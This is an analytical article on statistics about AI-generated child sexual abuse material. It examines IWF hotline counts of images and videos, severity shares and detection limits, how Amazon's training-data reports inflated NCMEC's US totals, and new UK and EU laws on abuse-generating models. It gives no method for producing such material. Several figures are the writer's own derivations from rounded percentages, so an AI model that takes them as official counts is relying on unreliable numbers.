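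The count itself is much more informative. Analysts found 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025, which leaves about 2,157 for the second half, so a single large batch can't account for the year's total. In July 2024, when the IWF knew of only a few such videos, Sexton tentatively forecast that there would be more and that they would be more realistic.

The number of still images fell from 2024 to 2025. The IWF doesn't state this in its releases, but it follows from its figures. It counted 15,036 realistic AI images and videos over the two years, 8,029 of them in 2025. That leaves 7,007 for 2024, of which 13 were videos and 6,994 were still images.

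| Realistic AI material | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | not given |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | not given |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | not given |

Still images fell by 34% in 2025. All AI items together rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The IWF's earlier count for 2024 was 7,063 rather than 7,007; the lower figure would make the rise 15%. The number of reports more than doubled in the same year, so the average number of items per report fell from 36 to about 16.

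AI CSAM grew by 14% in 2025 if one counts items, 154% if one counts reports and 26,385% if one counts videos. The video figure alone doesn't show that the hotline recorded fewer still images than in 2024.

The IWF suggested that people making this material may have switched from still images to video as video software became easier to get. It said this was its analysts' impression, not something they record. If people did switch, they didn't give up still images for long, since analysts assessed 6,310 realistic ones in the first half of 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, notes that the new figures cover only still images, and the IWF does not appear to have published a video count for 2026, so it is unknown whether videos kept increasing after 2025.

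The charity compared the 6,310 images with 4,512 for the whole of 2025 and reported a 40% increase. Its annual data for 2025 give 4,586, which would make the increase 38%. The choice of comparison year makes more difference than this 74-image discrepancy. The hotline recorded 6,994 still images in 2024, so the half-year total exceeded the full-year figure for 2025 but not for 2024. However, comparing six months with twelve obscures how much faster the images were arriving. The monthly average was about 580 in 2024, 380 in 2025 and 1,050 in early 2026, which is 2.75 times the 2025 rate and 1.8 times the 2024 rate.

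### Severity moved into the videos

Of the AI videos found in 2025, 65% were in Category A, the most severe. The IWF puts the share among other criminal videos at 43%. This large gap fits the charity's view that people use AI to produce more severe material, though a few prolific makers could strongly affect these figures too.

The still images appear to have become less severe. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, its data page for 2025, puts 23% of AI still images in Category A, compared with 33% for 2024 and 2025 combined. If both figures are right, the share in 2024 must have been about 40%. With videos included, Category A's share of all realistic AI items hardly changed, from about 40% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, even as much of the most severe material shifted from still images to video.

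This calculation relies on rounded percentages, and the IWF's pages aren't always clear about which period they cover. The Category A share also seems to have fallen among images not made with AI, which could mean that the hotline was looking at different sites. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the IWF's statement, in the summary of its March 2026 report, that "the volume and severity of AI imagery has increased exponentially". Volume had risen by 14% and the Category A share by about one point, although the claim would have been reasonable for videos alone.

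### What the totals depend on

The IWF cautions that its rising count of AI videos depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Like the hotline's other totals, it can change because analysts search differently, even if nothing has changed online. Changes in searching may partly explain why the count of still images fell in 2025 and rebounded in 2026, but the IWF hasn't published how much time analysts spent searching for AI material in each period.

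Another problem lowers the counts. In its data for 2024, the IWF explained that analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests it, and acknowledged that the true number could be higher. This was probably a minor problem when most AI images had obvious faults. In 2025, however, analysts said they could no longer rely on an overly polished look to identify AI images, because many now looked as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. According to the March 2026 summary, analysts often recognise an image as AI-generated only because they know the victim.

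The hotline is therefore likely to mistake a growing share of AI images for real ones as they improve, particularly images of children whom no analyst recognises. A rise in the count is probably real or even understated, but a fall could mean only that analysts were fooled more often. The two errors work in different directions, and nobody has measured either. The hotline does seem to have found far more AI video in 2025 than in 2024, but any growth rate for AI CSAM across the internet would be much less certain.

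### One per cent of the images

In 2025 the hotline recorded 449,298 criminal still images, of which 4,586 (1%) were made with AI. At the second forum study's pace of 39 seconds an image, assessing those 4,586 would take about 50 hours. Videos must take longer, but the IWF has published no timings for them. Even at ten minutes each, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 3,443 AI videos would take about 570 hours, or roughly a third of one person's working year.

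These estimates leave out the time analysts spend searching, checking AI material that turns out to be legal, and getting pages removed. More than one person may also have to assess each image. Sexton told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2025 that the process involves "a certain number of votes and a certain number of humans" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). But the true figure would have to be many times higher for AI material to take up most of the time of the hotline's 31 analysts and assessors.

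The analysts were more worried about what they couldn't tell from an image than about the hours spent assessing it. In October 2024 a senior analyst using the pseudonym Jeff told the IWF that hundreds of new images could overwhelm the charity and the police, who can't always tell whether an image shows a real child in need of help. In 2023 Sexton had made the same argument about wasted time. One of its assumptions, that AI images would become indistinguishable from photographs, had largely come true by 2025.

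It is less clear whether the predicted consequence followed. Mistaking an AI image for a photograph doesn't add much work at the hotline, because the law, the grading and the removal process are the same for both. The extra work falls mainly on investigators who try to identify the child. The National Crime Agency said in March 2026 that it and the police were safeguarding over 1,200 children a month in relation to online abuse, about the same number as in July 2023. This is weak evidence that AI images had not stopped the work. The rounded total doesn't show whether each child took longer to find, or whether the police would have reached more children without the AI images.

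There is little evidence on staffing. IWF's *For me, it was always about the mission* mentions that the charity was recruiting for the team in October 2026, but it could have been doing so for any of several reasons.

Children's own reports may be the more pressing kind of extra work, because the child in each case is known to exist and has asked for help. Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of suspected faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of*, a summary of an IWF release. By the end of June, analysts had acted on 268 reports with such imagery as confirmed child sexual abuse material. "Suspected faked" is broader than AI-generated, and greater awareness of the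 service could explain some of the increase.

### The American figures

Much larger numbers come from the United States, where technology companies report suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Nearly half a million of the 2025 reports came in the first half of the year.

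Most of these reports had nothing to do with AI-generated images. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, explained after a Bloomberg investigation that about 380,000 of those in the first half of 2025 came from Amazon. Amazon had scanned data that it might use to train AI models and found copies of known images of real victims. None of its reports concerned AI-generated material, but they counted as AI-related because, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI" and no way to specify the connection.

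For the full year, Amazon accounted for 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. NCMEC's *The work never stops* says Amazon's reports contained no actionable information. Amazon told Engadget, in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that it would not know enough to make the reports actionable.

That leaves roughly 400,000 reports. More than 12,000 of them concerned abuse material that companies had found in training data. Just over 7,000, about 0.5% of the headline total of 1.5 million, concerned users generating or possessing AI CSAM. Other reports involved chats, files and activity with some link to AI, so the 7,000 figure doesn't cover every relevant report, but it is a far better guide than 1.5 million to how often companies caught people with AI CSAM.

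Techdirt objected that the public, lawmakers and researchers had believed for months that the American figures described a flood of AI-generated images. NCMEC now separates Amazon's reports in its published data, which answers most of that objection. No comparable dispute over the IWF's statistics seems to have arisen. The British counts are better protected against this mistake because an analyst has to look at the material and confirm that it is criminal before it enters the total. But they include only what a small team happened to find and recognise, whereas the American total includes almost anything a company ticked a box for.

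### New offences and optional testing

AI CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but the law did not clearly cover the software for making it or the written instructions. IWF pointed out in its *Criminal Justice Bill report stage briefing* (2024) that a 2015 law against "paedophile manuals" applied only to the abuse of real children and left out pseudo-photographs. The charity campaigned for new offences covering both the software and the instructions, and the government announced them in February 2025 as part of the Crime and Policing Bill.

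Sexton supported the changes in evidence to the bill's committee that March. He said analysts had found dozens of models built to produce images of particular victims, and in one instance 128, each for a different victim. According to IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025), he hoped the clauses would let the charity get such software taken down and would remove "some of the ambiguity there is online about what is legal", because people sometimes did things they would have avoided had they known it was a crime.

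Taking the software down seems the more straightforward of the two benefits on British servers, but it will be harder elsewhere. Of the 74 sites with AI material that the hotline dealt with between April and September 2024, 27 were on servers in Russia and 16 in the United States. Some people would plausibly be deterred, but Sexton offered no evidence of how many.

By March 2026 the bill had reached the House of Lords. The government's wording of the offence, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. Pandey reported that by October the government had made it illegal to adapt a model for this purpose or to distribute one, with up to five years in prison for developing such a model. A government spokesperson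 said at the time that "we are going further by banning AI models", so it is a little unclear whether every part of the ban was already in force.

The wording covers software designed or altered for abuse. A general-purpose image generator that people can misuse, but that nobody made for abuse, would seem to fall outside it. This is why the IWF cares so much about safety testing. Companies and charities have had difficulty checking whether a model can produce illegal images, since a test that produces one might itself be a crime. The government has planned to let designated bodies carry out such tests. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, welcomed the plan in March 2026 and named the charity as one of the bodies that might carry them out.

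But the plan allows testing without requiring it. The IWF says companies have no legal duty to test a model for these risks before release, or to share the results if they do. It wants testing and safeguards to be mandatory. In a Savanta poll it published, 78% of 2,204 British adults agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before release. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that "nothing is off the table" but did not commit to a law.

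Existing images are a separate problem, and the rules on detecting them have tightened. Sexton told the Lords committee in 2025 that more than 200 companies and other members took the charity's data, including a list of over 3 million hashes, but that the IWF often couldn't see where or how the larger ones used it. He wanted regular public reporting, as in Australia. He also objected to a proposed threshold of 700,000 monthly British users for some services, calling it "rather arbitrary" because a site with 600,000 could trade abuse images without having to check for them. In November 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. That should make it harder to recirculate known AI images, though not to share new ones.

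A European Union ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban regulates AI systems rather than the people who collect the images. According to the IWF's policy overview, AI CSAM is still not illegal in every member state. A proposed directive would criminalise producing and distributing it throughout the EU, and the IWF was still pressing for European action in autumn 2026.
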